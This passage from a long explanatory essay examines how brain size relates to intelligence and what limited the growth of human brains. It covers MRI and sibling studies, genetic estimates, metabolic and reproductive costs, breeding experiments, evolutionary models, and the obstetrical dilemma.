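Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems, because they all have the same basic kind of brain. The first study to compare IQ with brain size measured by MRI, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 in men, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It included only 20 men, and later studies have mostly found much weaker correlations.

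Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence. Earlier meta-analyses of overlapping data had given 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31, so the team also checked how much the estimate depended on the analyst's choices. They identified 27 reasonable ways to select the studies, for example by age or test quality, and 16 reasonable ways to combine them. The 432 analyses gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. The team also found signs that selective reporting had inflated the correlation somewhat. However, they lowered their own estimate by entering 30 of the 454 results as zero, because the original researchers had reported only that those correlations were not significant.

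The largest scan studies use volunteers from UK Biobank, a British health project. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) studied 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a brain scan and at least one cognitive test. They found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence, after allowing for age and sex. An earlier analysis of 13,608 people from the same project found only 0.19, but it relied on a single two-minute test. Scores on such a short test depend partly on luck, which lowers the measured correlation. Cox and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating intelligence from what four different tests had in common.

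To turn their correlation into test points, we need to know how much brains and scores vary. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The brains in the UK Biobank sample averaged 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111 for men and women together. But the correlation compares people of the same sex, so we need the spread within one sex, σ. Cox and colleagues cite a difference between men's and women's average brain volumes of about 1.41 standard deviations. With equal numbers of each,

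111² = σ² + (1.41σ ÷ 2)²

which makes σ about 91 cubic centimetres. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score 0.276 standard deviations higher on average, so 100 extra cubic centimetres go with

0.276 × 15 × (100 ÷ 91) ≈ 4.5 points

This figure doesn't hold for comparisons between men and women. Men's brains are about 128 cubic centimetres larger on average, which should give men an advantage of nearly 6 points, yet the sexes have almost the same average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other differences in the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size. If so, a better arrangement can raise intelligence as much as an extra 128 cubic centimetres.

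### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

Good childhood nutrition might enlarge the brain and separately raise test scores, without the larger brain causing the higher scores. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood.

Comparing siblings also rules out a less obvious explanation for the correlation between brain size and IQ. Suppose that people with high IQs tended to marry people with large brains. Their children would inherit genes for both, and the two traits would be correlated in the population even if neither affected the other. But chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child receives. A child who got a gene for a larger brain would be no more likely than a brother or sister to get an unrelated gene for a higher IQ from elsewhere in the genome, so the correlation would disappear when siblings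 were compared.

Early studies of siblings had fewer than 100 participants and found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher on intelligence tests. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) used much larger samples in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*. Within families, the correlation between brain size and intelligence was 0.18 among 1,022 people with brain scans. The correlation between head size and intelligence was 0.19 among 2,698 people with head measurements. Both figures include a correction for measurement error.

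These correlations are about two-thirds as strong as the one in UK Biobank, so part of that correlation may come from differences between families. The rest could still have a cause other than brain size, such as a difficult birth that harmed both one twin's brain growth and their later learning.

If larger brains raise intelligence, gene variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise test scores too. But variants that raise test scores need not enlarge the brain, because they might improve it in other ways. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020), as described by Lee and Morris (2025), found this pattern. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction. Of the 243 most clearly linked to intelligence, only 151, or 62 per cent, affected brain volume in the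 same direction.

Lee and Morris conclude that the relationship between brain volume and intelligence is probably causal, but they warn that the pattern weakened when larger studies added more genetic variants. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain important regions. This would fit the comparisons between species, where brains of similar weight can contain very different numbers of neurons.

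A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3 points per 100 cubic centimetres if siblings' brain sizes and scores both vary less than strangers' do, and by about the same proportion. At 3 to 4.5 points per 100 cubic centimetres, doubling the brain would add roughly 24 to 37 points if intelligence rises with the logarithm of brain size, as in the earlier example. Nobody has a brain that large, so these figures are guesses.

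On the same assumption, the increase in brain size from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, would add only 38 to 58 points. That seems far too little to explain the difference between people and an animal with an ape-sized brain and probably no language. Better wiring and culture must explain much of the difference, unless extra tissue added far more intelligence when brains were small.

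### What growing brains tell us about returns

Yudkowsky also thinks that better wiring, which he calls better algorithms, explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He argues that if quadrupling an australopith's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much faster, because natural selection can change an organ's size quickly. But he still finds the growth of hominin brains informative. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper about whether self-improving AI systems would keep making large gains, he argues that hominin evolution shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns.

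Yudkowsky argues that selection should move energy between the brain, the immune system and other parts of the body until the last unit used by each adds the same fitness. Suppose that a mutation then allows the brain to do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would add little fitness, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose house is already bright enough would use more efficient bulbs to save electricity rather than add lamps. But hominin brains grew, and Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, that larger brains still made hominins substantially more intelligent, and that more intelligent hominins still had substantially more surviving children.

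He argues that reaching human-level intelligence did not require an enormous increase in brain tissue, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He also sees no sign that evolution took ten times as long to make each successive improvement.

The main objection is that fossils record brain size but not intelligence or fitness, so we can't tell what caused the growth. Brains could have grown because each gram of tissue added more intelligence, because intelligence led to more offspring, or because food became easier to find. In the earlier example, halving the burden of maintaining brain tissue doubled the brain's size, even though each added gram brought less intelligence than the one before. A fourfold increase in size is only two doublings, which fits steeply diminishing returns as well as constant ones. To distinguish these possibilities, someone would need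 to measure the intelligence of *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* without relying on brain size.

The timing argument has the same problem, and it also depends on how strongly selection favoured intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks this selection probably grew stronger over hominin history. If it did, improvements could have continued at a steady rate even as each became harder to find.

Brains might even have evolved to be larger without selection for intelligence. In the growth model from *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, genes control how a female's energy is divided among her growing brain, her ovaries and the rest of her body. Her fertility depends on how many follicles in her ovaries are ready to release eggs, and selection for more of these follicles enlarges the brain as a by-product. The model matches the final brain and body sizes of several *Homo* species quite well, but its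 authors have not yet compared it with alternatives. This explanation is therefore only a possibility. If correct, it would undermine Yudkowsky's inference.

Human achievements can't settle the question either. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but people also far outnumber chimpanzees and can share what they learn through speech and writing. Yudkowsky accepts that the more of the difference we attribute to numbers and communication, the less we can attribute to the individual brain.

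He also accepts that we can infer little from the record about the size of the returns, and that they may have levelled off recently. One of his examples is John von Neumann, a famously intelligent mathematician who had only one child. Unless brains grew as a by-product, the fossils support his more modest conclusion that extra brain tissue remained useful up to the modern size. But we can't tell from them how much intelligence it added, or whether the next 100 grams would have added much less.

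### How much room is left at the same size?

Intelligence could also increase without more brain tissue, and living people show there is a lot of room for this. A correlation of 0.276 means brain volume accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in intelligence. Among people with the same brain volume, IQ scores would still have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.276²), or 14.4 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Two such people picked at random would differ by about 16 points on average.

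Other features of the brain explain some of this. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 672 older people in which brain size alone accounted for about 12 per cent of the differences in intelligence. Adding other measures, such as the condition of the white matter, raised that to as much as 21 per cent. In older people, though, some of these measures may show how well the brain has aged rather than how well it originally worked.

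Genes explain a good deal more of the variation in IQ, with estimates usually between 50 and 80 per cent, according to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*. Polygenic scores predict some of these differences even within families. Lee and Morris cite a study in which accounting for the parents' polygenic scores reduced the effect of a child's own score on IQ by about 20 per cent. Most of the score's predictive power therefore comes from the child's genes rather than the home the parents provide.

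### Hsu's extrapolation

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu argued that a person with all the favourable genetic variants would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence and that each has two versions, one slightly better than the other. For simplicity, suppose also that each person has one copy of each gene, with the version decided by a coin toss. The average person then has 5,000 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. Nearly everyone has between 4,800 and 5,200. A person with all 10,000 would be 5,000, or 100 standard deviations, above average.

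Hsu translated this into more than 1,000 IQ points, though he doubted that the scale means anything at that level. IQ scores are based on rank. The highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and scores much above that have no agreed meaning.

Hsu's calculation assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up. Researchers estimate these effects from living people, nearly all of whom are within four standard deviations of the average, so his figure extends the trend about 25 times as far as the data go. Two variants that each speed up learning might do little more together than either does alone. Some effects may also depend on circumstances. For example, a variant that makes children enjoy reading will raise their scores only if they have books.

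Breeding shows that small effects can add up well beyond a population's original range. Modern broiler chickens weigh more than four times as much as the broilers of 1957 did at the same age, largely because breeders kept selecting the fastest-growing birds. This supports Hsu's argument, but the chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure. Growth is also a simpler trait than intelligence, and breeding has not made these birds anywhere near 100 standard deviations more intelligent.

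By the logic of Algernon's law, it is a serious concern that a variant which raises intelligence but is still at a frequency of 50 per cent may have a harmful side effect. But its effect on intelligence may also be too small for selection to have spread it to everyone yet. If the genetic differences in Hsu's example have a standard deviation of 10 IQ points, each variant is worth a fifth of a point. Even if 15 extra points led to 5 per cent more children, a fifth of a point would lead to only about 0.07 per cent more. By Bostrom and Sandberg's method, such a variant would take about 14,000 generations, or 350,000 years, to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. Many harmless improvements could therefore still be spreading, but nobody knows what share of the variants are harmless.

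The calculation also depends on how common the worse versions are. Many may be rare, slightly harmful mutations that arose recently and have survived by chance. Most people then already have the better version at almost every place, and there is much less left to gain:

| Share of people with the worse version at each place | Distance from the average to the best combination |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 standard deviations |
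| 10% | 33 standard deviations |
| 1% | 10 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 3 standard deviations |

These distances are in standard deviations of the genetic differences, which are somewhat smaller than standard deviations of IQ. If the effects keep adding up, the best combination would still be beyond the highest scorer alive today if the typical worse version has a frequency of 1 per cent, but not if its frequency is 0.1 per cent.

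Changing common variants could in theory raise intelligence far more than removing rare mutations, but removing rare mutations is probably safer. A rare mutation that slightly damages the brain is more likely to be simply harmful than part of a useful trade-off, so correcting it need not make anything else worse. Common variants are more likely to have survived because they help elsewhere in the body.

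## Did the cost in food and slow reproduction stop brain growth?

If a whole brain uses 400 kilocalories a day, as given earlier, another 100 grams would use about 30. That is less than a third of a banana, but the tissue needs it even on days when there is nothing to eat. The fitness formula includes this energy use in C(s), which is measured in lost offspring, so we first need to explain how using more kilocalories leads to fewer children.

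### From kilocalories to children

A child's brain competes with the rest of the body for energy. In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues compared scans of the brain's glucose use with records of children's growth. They found that the brain's consumption peaks at about age five, when it equals 66 per cent of the body's resting energy use and 43 per cent of the child's daily energy needs. Body growth is slowest at around the same age and speeds up later, as the brain's needs decline. Older estimates, such as those in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, put the brain's share of resting energy at 87 per cent in newborns and 44 per cent at age five. They relied on brain weight, but a gram of brain uses much more energy in a five-year-old than in a newborn.

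The timing doesn't prove that the brain holds the body back, because a small body also needs less food, which is useful while a child still depends on adults. But if a larger brain slows growth, it also delays maturity, and a woman who could have children for 20 years loses 5 per cent of that time by starting a year later. Her children's brains also take energy from her, first through the placenta and then through milk. If each child needs her for 10 per cent longer before she can have the next, she will have about 9 per cent fewer children.

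A larger brain can make up for some of this by helping its owner find food. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) could find only one direct test of whether good feeding decisions lead to more offspring. It followed six female baboons and found that those that came closest to the best possible diet as yearlings lived longer and had more young. The pattern was very consistent, but six animals are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

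### Did a smaller gut make room for the brain?

Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis* in 1995. They had noticed that people don't seem to use much more energy at rest than other mammals of the same size, despite their large brains, and they concluded that some other organ must use less. By their figures, a 65-kilogram person's brain is about 850 grams heavier than a typical primate of that weight would have, and the gut is about 780 grams lighter. Brain tissue uses 11.2 watts per kilogram and gut tissue 12.2, so the extra brain needs

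0.85 × 11.2 ≈ 9.5 watts

and the smaller gut saves

0.78 × 12.2 ≈ 9.5 watts

A short gut can't get enough nourishment from leaves and other tough plants, so on this hypothesis hominins could support larger brains only once they ate richer food, such as meat.

The near-perfect match that made the idea famous comes from a single species. In 2011, Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* reports that guts and other energy-intensive organs were no smaller in species with larger brains, after adjusting for fat-free body mass. Species with larger brains did tend to have less fat. Fat keeps an animal alive through a famine but weighs it down, while a good brain might help it find food, so the two could be alternative protections against hunger.

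Comparisons within species have given mixed results. In *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (2016), Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues mention a wood frog species in which individuals with larger brains had smaller guts. Their own study of 60 pipefish, relatives of the seahorse, found no link between brain size and gut size, but females with larger brains carried less fat. That was the only clear result among about 17 correlations between the brain and other tissues, so it may have been chance.

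People don't fit the pattern with fat, since they have larger brains and more fat than other apes. The simplest explanation is that they use more energy in total. In 2016, Herman Pontzer and colleagues measured daily energy use in 141 people and 56 great apes. Each drank water containing heavier forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses both in water but also loses oxygen in carbon dioxide, so the difference between the two rates shows how much energy it has used. After allowing for body size, people used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

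The human energy surplus is easily enough to run a larger brain. A gorilla has about 30 billion neurons, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. At the same energy per neuron as ours, its brain would use about 140 kilocalories a day. That is 260 fewer than our brain uses, while the human surplus is 635. Much of this surplus comes from a higher resting metabolic rate, which earlier comparisons missed. One likely reason they missed it is that fat uses very little energy, so comparing by total body weight makes people's energy use look lower than it is.

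The result replaces Aiello and Wheeler's fixed energy budget with one that grew. Hominins still had to find another 400 kilocalories of food every day. The human gut is also small, so hominins may have saved some energy there, even though other mammals did not.

The body could also have saved energy on muscle, which accounts for about a fifth of a man's resting energy use. In *A trade-off between cognitive and physical performance*, Longman, Stock and Wells (2017) asked 62 student rowers to row as hard as they could for three minutes, memorise words for three minutes, and then do both at once. Doing both cut their power by 12.6 per cent and the number of words they remembered by 9.7 per cent. The team took the smaller drop in memory as a sign that the body protects the brain's fuel supply first. But they did not measure fuel, and the rowers could have lost power because memorising words distracted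 them. Undernourished babies provide better evidence that the brain takes priority, because their brains often keep growing while their muscles fall behind.

### How many hours of eating does a brain take?

Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 how long a primate would have to feed each day to support a given body and brain. A body of M kilograms with N billion neurons needs

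70 × M^0.75 + 6N kilocalories a day

The first term is the usual estimate of an animal's resting needs. The second follows from Herculano-Houzel's finding that neurons use similar amounts of energy in different species. A feeding primate takes in roughly

25.4 × M^0.526 kilocalories an hour

A person of 70 kilograms with 86 billion neurons would need 1,694 + 516 = 2,210 kilocalories and would take in 237 an hour, which means 9.3 hours of feeding every day. (The 516 for the brain is higher than the usual 400, but using 400 would save only half an hour.)

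As bodies get larger, their needs rise faster than the rate at which they can feed, so a big body leaves less for the brain. With eight hours of feeding a day, the formulas allow:

| Body mass | Neurons it can support |
|---|---|
| 25 kg | 54 billion |
| 50 kg | 46 billion |
| 75 kg | 31 billion |
| 100 kg | 13 billion |

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that great apes used their energy for large bodies, and that hominins could have both a large body and a large brain only after they learned to cook. Cooked food is softer and yields more energy, so each hour of eating provides more calories.

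The feeding rate is the weak point of the calculation. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* points out that the rate comes from ten living primates that eat mostly fruit and other plants, whereas early hominins probably ate more meat and fat. The result is also very sensitive to this rate. If people took in 276 kilocalories an hour instead of 237, an increase of only 16 per cent, eight hours of feeding would be enough. Cooking could easily provide that increase, but so could eating marrow or pounding roots with a stone.

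The dates don't support cooking as the original cause either. The earliest fires that *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* mentions are about 1.5 million years old, and by then *Homo ergaster* already had a brain of 825 millilitres, nearly twice the size of an australopith's. Cooking fits Gingerich's second phase of growth better. That phase began about 700,000 years ago, and control of fire seems to have become established in the Middle Pleistocene, about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago.

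People who cook spend far less than eight hours a day eating, so a lack of time to eat can't be why brains stopped at their present size. The time and danger of finding food still could be.

### The grey ceiling

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argue that slow reproduction sets its own limit on brain size. In many groups of mammals, species with larger brains mature later and have fewer young, so their numbers recover more slowly after a drought or an epidemic. Above some brain size, which they call the *grey ceiling*, a population would reproduce too slowly to persist.

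Suppose, as an invented example, that every mother lives to 38, half of all babies are daughters, and 45 per cent of daughters survive to breed.

| | First birth | Years between births | Births | Daughters who survive to breed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 14 | 6 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Ape with a larger brain | 17 | 7 | 4 | 0.9 |
| The same ape with help from others | 17 | 4 | 6 | 1.35 |

The second population shrinks by a tenth each generation and eventually dies out. Its numbers would hold steady if its larger brains raised the survival rate of its young from 45 to 50 per cent.

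A grey ceiling differs from a fitness optimum because it works through extinction. Individuals with larger brains might keep outcompeting their neighbours, for instance by taking their food, even as the population shrank. The species that survive to be studied would then be those whose brains stayed below the ceiling.

Isler and van Schaik estimated that hominins who lived and reproduced like great apes would have reached the ceiling at a brain size of roughly 600 to 700 cubic centimetres. *Homo habilis*, at 609, was close to this limit, and every larger-brained hominin exceeded it. The researchers think our ancestors exceeded it because fathers, grandmothers and others helped feed mothers and children. Although human children take much longer to grow up, hunter-gatherer mothers typically have a baby every three or four years, compared with every five or six for chimpanzees.

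Dunbar and Shultz doubt that help of this kind leads to large brains, because marmosets and tamarins, whose fathers carry the young, have smaller brains than expected. This is a fair objection to any claim that help alone is enough, but it is less of a problem for the grey ceiling. These monkeys usually have twins, so they may use the help to raise more young instead of cleverer ones.

People reproduce faster than chimpanzees, even though our brains are more than three times the size. Our ancestors therefore do not seem to have been anywhere near the point at which their populations could no longer recover. The grey ceiling may explain why other apes' brains stayed small, but it does not explain well why ours stopped growing at about 1,400 cubic centimetres.

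### Guppies and fruit flies

Breeding experiments can show the drawbacks of a larger brain without comparing species. The guppy experiment described earlier began with descendants of fish from the Quare River in Trinidad. The researchers couldn't weigh a living fish's brain, so they let each pair breed at least twice, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes how they chose the next generation. In each of the three populations, they started with 75 pairs and calculated how much heavier or lighter each parent's brain was than expected for its body length. Offspring of the pairs with the largest brains for their length founded one line, and offspring of the pairs with the smallest founded another.

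The lines differed in relative brain size by 9 per cent after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that the difference was 15.4 per cent by the fifth generation, and that the large-brained fish had 11.9 per cent more neurons. Such a quick response means that wild guppies already carry plenty of genetic variation for brain size, so a lack of suitable mutations is not what keeps their brains small.

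The drawbacks appeared after only two generations. Large-brained males had guts about 20 per cent smaller than those of small-brained males, and in females the difference was about 8 per cent. Large-brained females also had about 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. If every brood were smaller by that much, a large-brained female would need about 23 per cent more broods to have as many offspring as a small-brained one (1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23). In a later test, large-brained fish did not eat more or digest their food better, and the females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. Biologists propose a similar sequence for people, in which the brain takes energy from growth and then from reproduction.

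The benefits depended on the task and the sex. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained female guppies learned better in the counting test, and that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. But when researchers tested 96 females on a task in which the rewarded choice kept changing, brain size made no difference to their learning. Males with larger brains even had more developed sexual traits, according to *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*. The researchers compared large-brained lines with small-brained ones, so these results don't show how either would compare with ordinary guppies.

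Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning rather than brain size. They offered flies two fruit jellies, one made bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both again without quinine and raised only the eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter, so flies that remembered the taste left more descendants. The experiment ran for 51 generations. From about the fifteenth, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter, and they could do the same with new foods.

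Mery and Kawecki then made larvae compete for scarce food against a standard strain. Larvae from the learning lines did worse than larvae from unselected lines, even though they had no use for the learning at that age. In a separate experiment, flies that had formed a long-term memory died about a fifth sooner than others when they had no food or water. So both the ability to learn and its use can put an animal at a disadvantage. Since nobody had selected these flies for bigger brains, the disadvantage can't come entirely from feeding more tissue.

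The experiments make it very likely that selection on brains and learning involves trade-offs. But they don't establish how large those trade-offs were for hominins, who, unlike guppies, could cook and get help from grandmothers.

### A mathematical model of brain growth

Mauricio González-Forero and co-workers have tried to calculate a human-sized brain from its costs. González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann (2017), in *A model for brain life history evolution*, published the first version, and the later ones follow the same steps:

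1. A female's energy supply depends on her body size and on how well she extracts energy from her surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Some of that energy maintains her tissues. A kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, and a kilogram of most other tissue uses 30.
3. Her genes divide what is left between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body, in proportions that change with age.
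4. Half of her brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which help her to extract more energy.
5. Her fertility depends on the mass of mature follicles in her ovaries, and her chance of surviving each year is fixed.

The model counts skill in terabytes, each of which takes 50 megajoules a year to remember. An adult has stopped learning when remembering what she knows uses up the whole allowance, so

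skill = 0.5 × 313 × brain mass ÷ 50

In the model, a brain twice as large always holds twice as much skill, so the model has no built-in design limit. A brain of 1.3 kilograms can hold about 4.1 terabytes and one of 0.6 kilograms about 1.9, though these figures are not measurements of anyone's memory.

In the 2017 version, a female faces only the environment, alone or with her mother's help. Even this simple setting produced brains and bodies roughly the size of ancient humans'. The largest brains evolved when the environment was moderately difficult. Presumably, an animal needs little skill when food is easy to get, and when food is too hard to get, even a skilled animal can't recover the energy its brain uses. This version contained no social challenges to compare, so it couldn't contradict the idea that social life enlarged our brains, although PBS NewsHour's *Why did humans evolve big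 brains?* (Hugo, 2017) reported that it did.

Later versions added three kinds of social challenge: cooperating with another individual, competing with one, and competing as a pair against another pair. The results best matched *Homo sapiens* when females spent 60 per cent of their effort on ecological challenges, 30 per cent on cooperation and 10 per cent on competition between groups. Cooperation made brains smaller, because each female could rely on her partner's skills. Competition between individuals could start an arms race in brain size, but these brains used too much energy to last. Human-sized brains also evolved only if the returns from learning diminished slowly. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* suggests that culture could slow this decline, since skilled people can keep learning useful things from what others have discovered.

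The 60–30–10 split is less informative than it looks. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come directly from data. The researchers chose the values of the three that set this split to best match adult brain and body sizes, and they adjusted several others by hand to match human development. The model should therefore be expected to reproduce the adult sizes. The course of evolution is a better test because the researchers did not fit the model to it, and the results are mixed. The simulated *Homo sapiens* grows at a plausible pace, but the brain size of the simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles.

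The model's fixed chance of survival also weakens the case against social explanations. Dunbar and Shultz think primates live in close-knit groups largely for protection against predators, and need large brains to keep those groups together. If so, the main benefit of a social brain is staying alive. In the model, brains don't affect survival, so social skill matters only when it brings in food. Dunbar and Shultz add that most primate species show no inventive foraging, although their brains vary a lot in size, which is hard to explain if finding food enlarged them.

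González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, then separated what selection acts on directly from what changes along with it. In this analysis, brains grow as a by-product, because genes that lead to more follicles late in life also tend to lead to larger brains under the same conditions of a difficult environment and slowly diminishing returns.

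The result is less surprising than it sounds, because survival is fixed in the model and fertility depends only on follicles, so only follicles could have been under direct selection. The brain still matters because its skills bring in the energy that grows the follicles. Most biologists would describe that as selection for a useful brain, just as they would say selection favours sharp teeth in a lion, even though teeth affect its offspring only through what it eats. A brain would be a by-product in the ordinary sense only if the genes enlarged it without the extra size helping reproduction at all.

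By the end of the simulation, slightly smaller brains would give females slightly more offspring, yet they don't evolve. Genes in the model control how energy is divided at each age, and every available change that would shrink the brain also does harm elsewhere. So the brain ends up slightly larger than the size at which B′(s) = C′(s). That condition assumes that selection can adjust brain size independently, and it may be only approximately right if it can't.

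In the model, brain growth could also stop without any limit on skill. Energy extraction can't exceed 1, so a female who already gets nearly all the available food gains almost nothing from more skill, but her extra brain tissue still uses energy. This is the case from the earlier table in which each added unit of intelligence brings fewer offspring than the last. But the researchers built in that upper limit, so the model illustrates the explanation without confirming it.

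### What would plentiful food change?

Food was probably one of the main limits on brain size. The brain size that hominins could sustain seems to have risen as they ate better and got more help with their children, as we should expect if energy was the obstacle. It is harder to show that a shortage of energy finally stopped brain growth, because nobody has measured how many fewer children a woman would have had 100,000 years ago if brains had been 100 grams larger.

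Plentiful food removes some of these costs and leaves others:

| Cost of a larger brain | With plentiful food |
|---|---|
| Fuel for an adult's brain | Almost gone |
| Time spent finding and eating food | Almost gone |
| Energy a mother needs for pregnancy and milk | Mostly gone |
| Slower growth and later maturity | Partly gone |
| Years of learning before independence | Remains |

Food only partly determines when children mature. In northern Europe, the average age of girls' first period fell from about 16 or 17 in the mid-nineteenth century to about 13 today, largely because of better nutrition. But in the largest scan studies, the human brain grows until about age 12, and a larger brain might take longer, however well the child ate. The large-brained female guppies had fewer young even with regular meals in the laboratory. Some of the trade-off may therefore come from how the body develops,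 which more food wouldn't change.

Brains seem to have shrunk after farming began, but food could still have been the main obstacle to their growth. Early farmers were often worse nourished than the hunter-gatherers before them, as their shorter skeletons and damaged teeth show. Most people have had enough to eat for only a few generations, far too few for selection to have enlarged the brain noticeably, and by then contraception had also weakened the link between food and family size. More food also would not help a mother whose baby's head was too large for her pelvis.

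## Did childbirth set the limit?

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described a conflict between walking upright and giving birth to babies with large heads, which he called the *obstetrical dilemma*. Hominins walked upright for at least two million years before their brains grew much. Washburn thought that walking upright required a narrow pelvis, but a baby with a large head needed a wide pelvis because it had to pass through the ring of bone in the middle. He suggested that selection favoured mothers who gave birth early, while the baby's head could still get through, and that human babies are helpless as a result.

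Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues report in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012) that a human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent in chimpanzees. They cite the zoologist Adolf Portmann's estimate that a human pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for a baby's brain to be as developed at birth as a chimpanzee's. If Washburn was right, human brains may have stopped evolving to be larger because hips couldn't get any wider and babies couldn't be born any earlier.

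### How tight is the fit?

In the 1940s the primatologist Adolph Schultz drew newborn heads inside the pelvic openings of several primates. Textbooks still reprint his diagram, in which the human head nearly fills the space while the heads of other great apes have plenty of room. In *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) remeasured the fit using 3D models of 130 female pelvises from 29 species. Schultz had measured every pelvis between the points that matter most in women, which made the openings of other primates look too large. He had also assumed that the top of the head comes first. Human babies usually lead with the back of the head and many monkeys with the face, and both positions take up less room.

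Humans still had the tightest fit of any ape, because our newborns have large heads and our pelvic opening is small for our body size. But several species of monkey and bushbaby had a tighter one. A newborn squirrel monkey's head has about 1.9 times the area of its mother's pelvic opening, and it gets through because her ligaments loosen during labour and the opening doubles in area. Even so, 16 per cent of squirrel monkeys in one captive colony were stillborn.

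Another team found that chimpanzees have about as tight a fit as people do, but they measured lower in the birth canal, where the bone at the back can tilt during labour to make more room. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues therefore consider the upper opening a fairer comparison.

A tight fit between baby and birth canal doesn't require upright walking or an unusually large brain. Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, reviewed records of births across placental mammals and found difficult labour in many species, including wild ones. Babies too large for the birth canal were especially common in species whose young are big and well developed at birth. Washburn's explanation could still be right for people, but the tight fit alone is weak evidence for it.

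### Does the pelvis decide when babies are born?

Dunsworth and colleagues challenged the idea that human babies are born early. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and 37 or 38 in gorillas. That is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our size. A newborn human's brain is 47 per cent larger than a newborn gorilla's. It seems undeveloped only in comparison with the adult human brain, because the brain grows so much after birth.

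They also questioned whether wide hips make walking harder. When a person lifts one foot, muscles at the side of the opposite hip keep the body from tipping over. Washburn's theory assumes that a wider pelvis gives body weight more leverage against those muscles. But in a study of 15 men and women, hip width did not predict this leverage, because the leverage also depends on how people move. Most studies comparing the energy men and women use to walk found no difference.

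Nor would a woman's pelvis have to be much wider for her baby to be born at a chimpanzee's stage of brain development. Dunsworth and colleagues estimate that this would require a newborn brain of 640 cubic centimetres, instead of 350 to 400, and up to 3 centimetres more room. The difference is small because the width of a sphere rises only with the cube root of its volume:

∛(640 ÷ 375) ≈ 1.20

A head 9 centimetres wide would therefore need to be about 20 per cent wider, an increase of slightly less than 2 centimetres. Some living women have a pelvis 3 centimetres wider than average, though that doesn't show that the average woman could have one that wide without harm.

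Dunsworth and colleagues think the mother's energy supply determines when pregnancy ends instead. People can't sustain more than about 2 to 2.5 times their resting energy use for long. Pregnant women reach roughly twice their usual resting rate by the sixth month, and another month in the womb after the ninth would probably take them past that limit. After birth the baby grows more slowly, so its mother can meet its energy needs. On this view, the pelvis evolved to fit the largest baby a mother could feed in the womb.

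The evidence for this limit is also disputed. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, point out that the proposed threshold comes from one study with a small sample. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* reports that, across species, a mother's metabolic rate does not predict newborn brain size or the length of pregnancy.

### What the two sides still dispute

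Martin Haeusler and co-workers defended the obstetrical dilemma in 2021. They reanalysed data from a study that had reported no link between hip width and the energy people use to walk and run, and found that women with wider hips used slightly more energy. Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, found a similar link in simulations of the hip muscles of 23 women. The link weakened by about two-thirds once they allowed for weight, height and speed.

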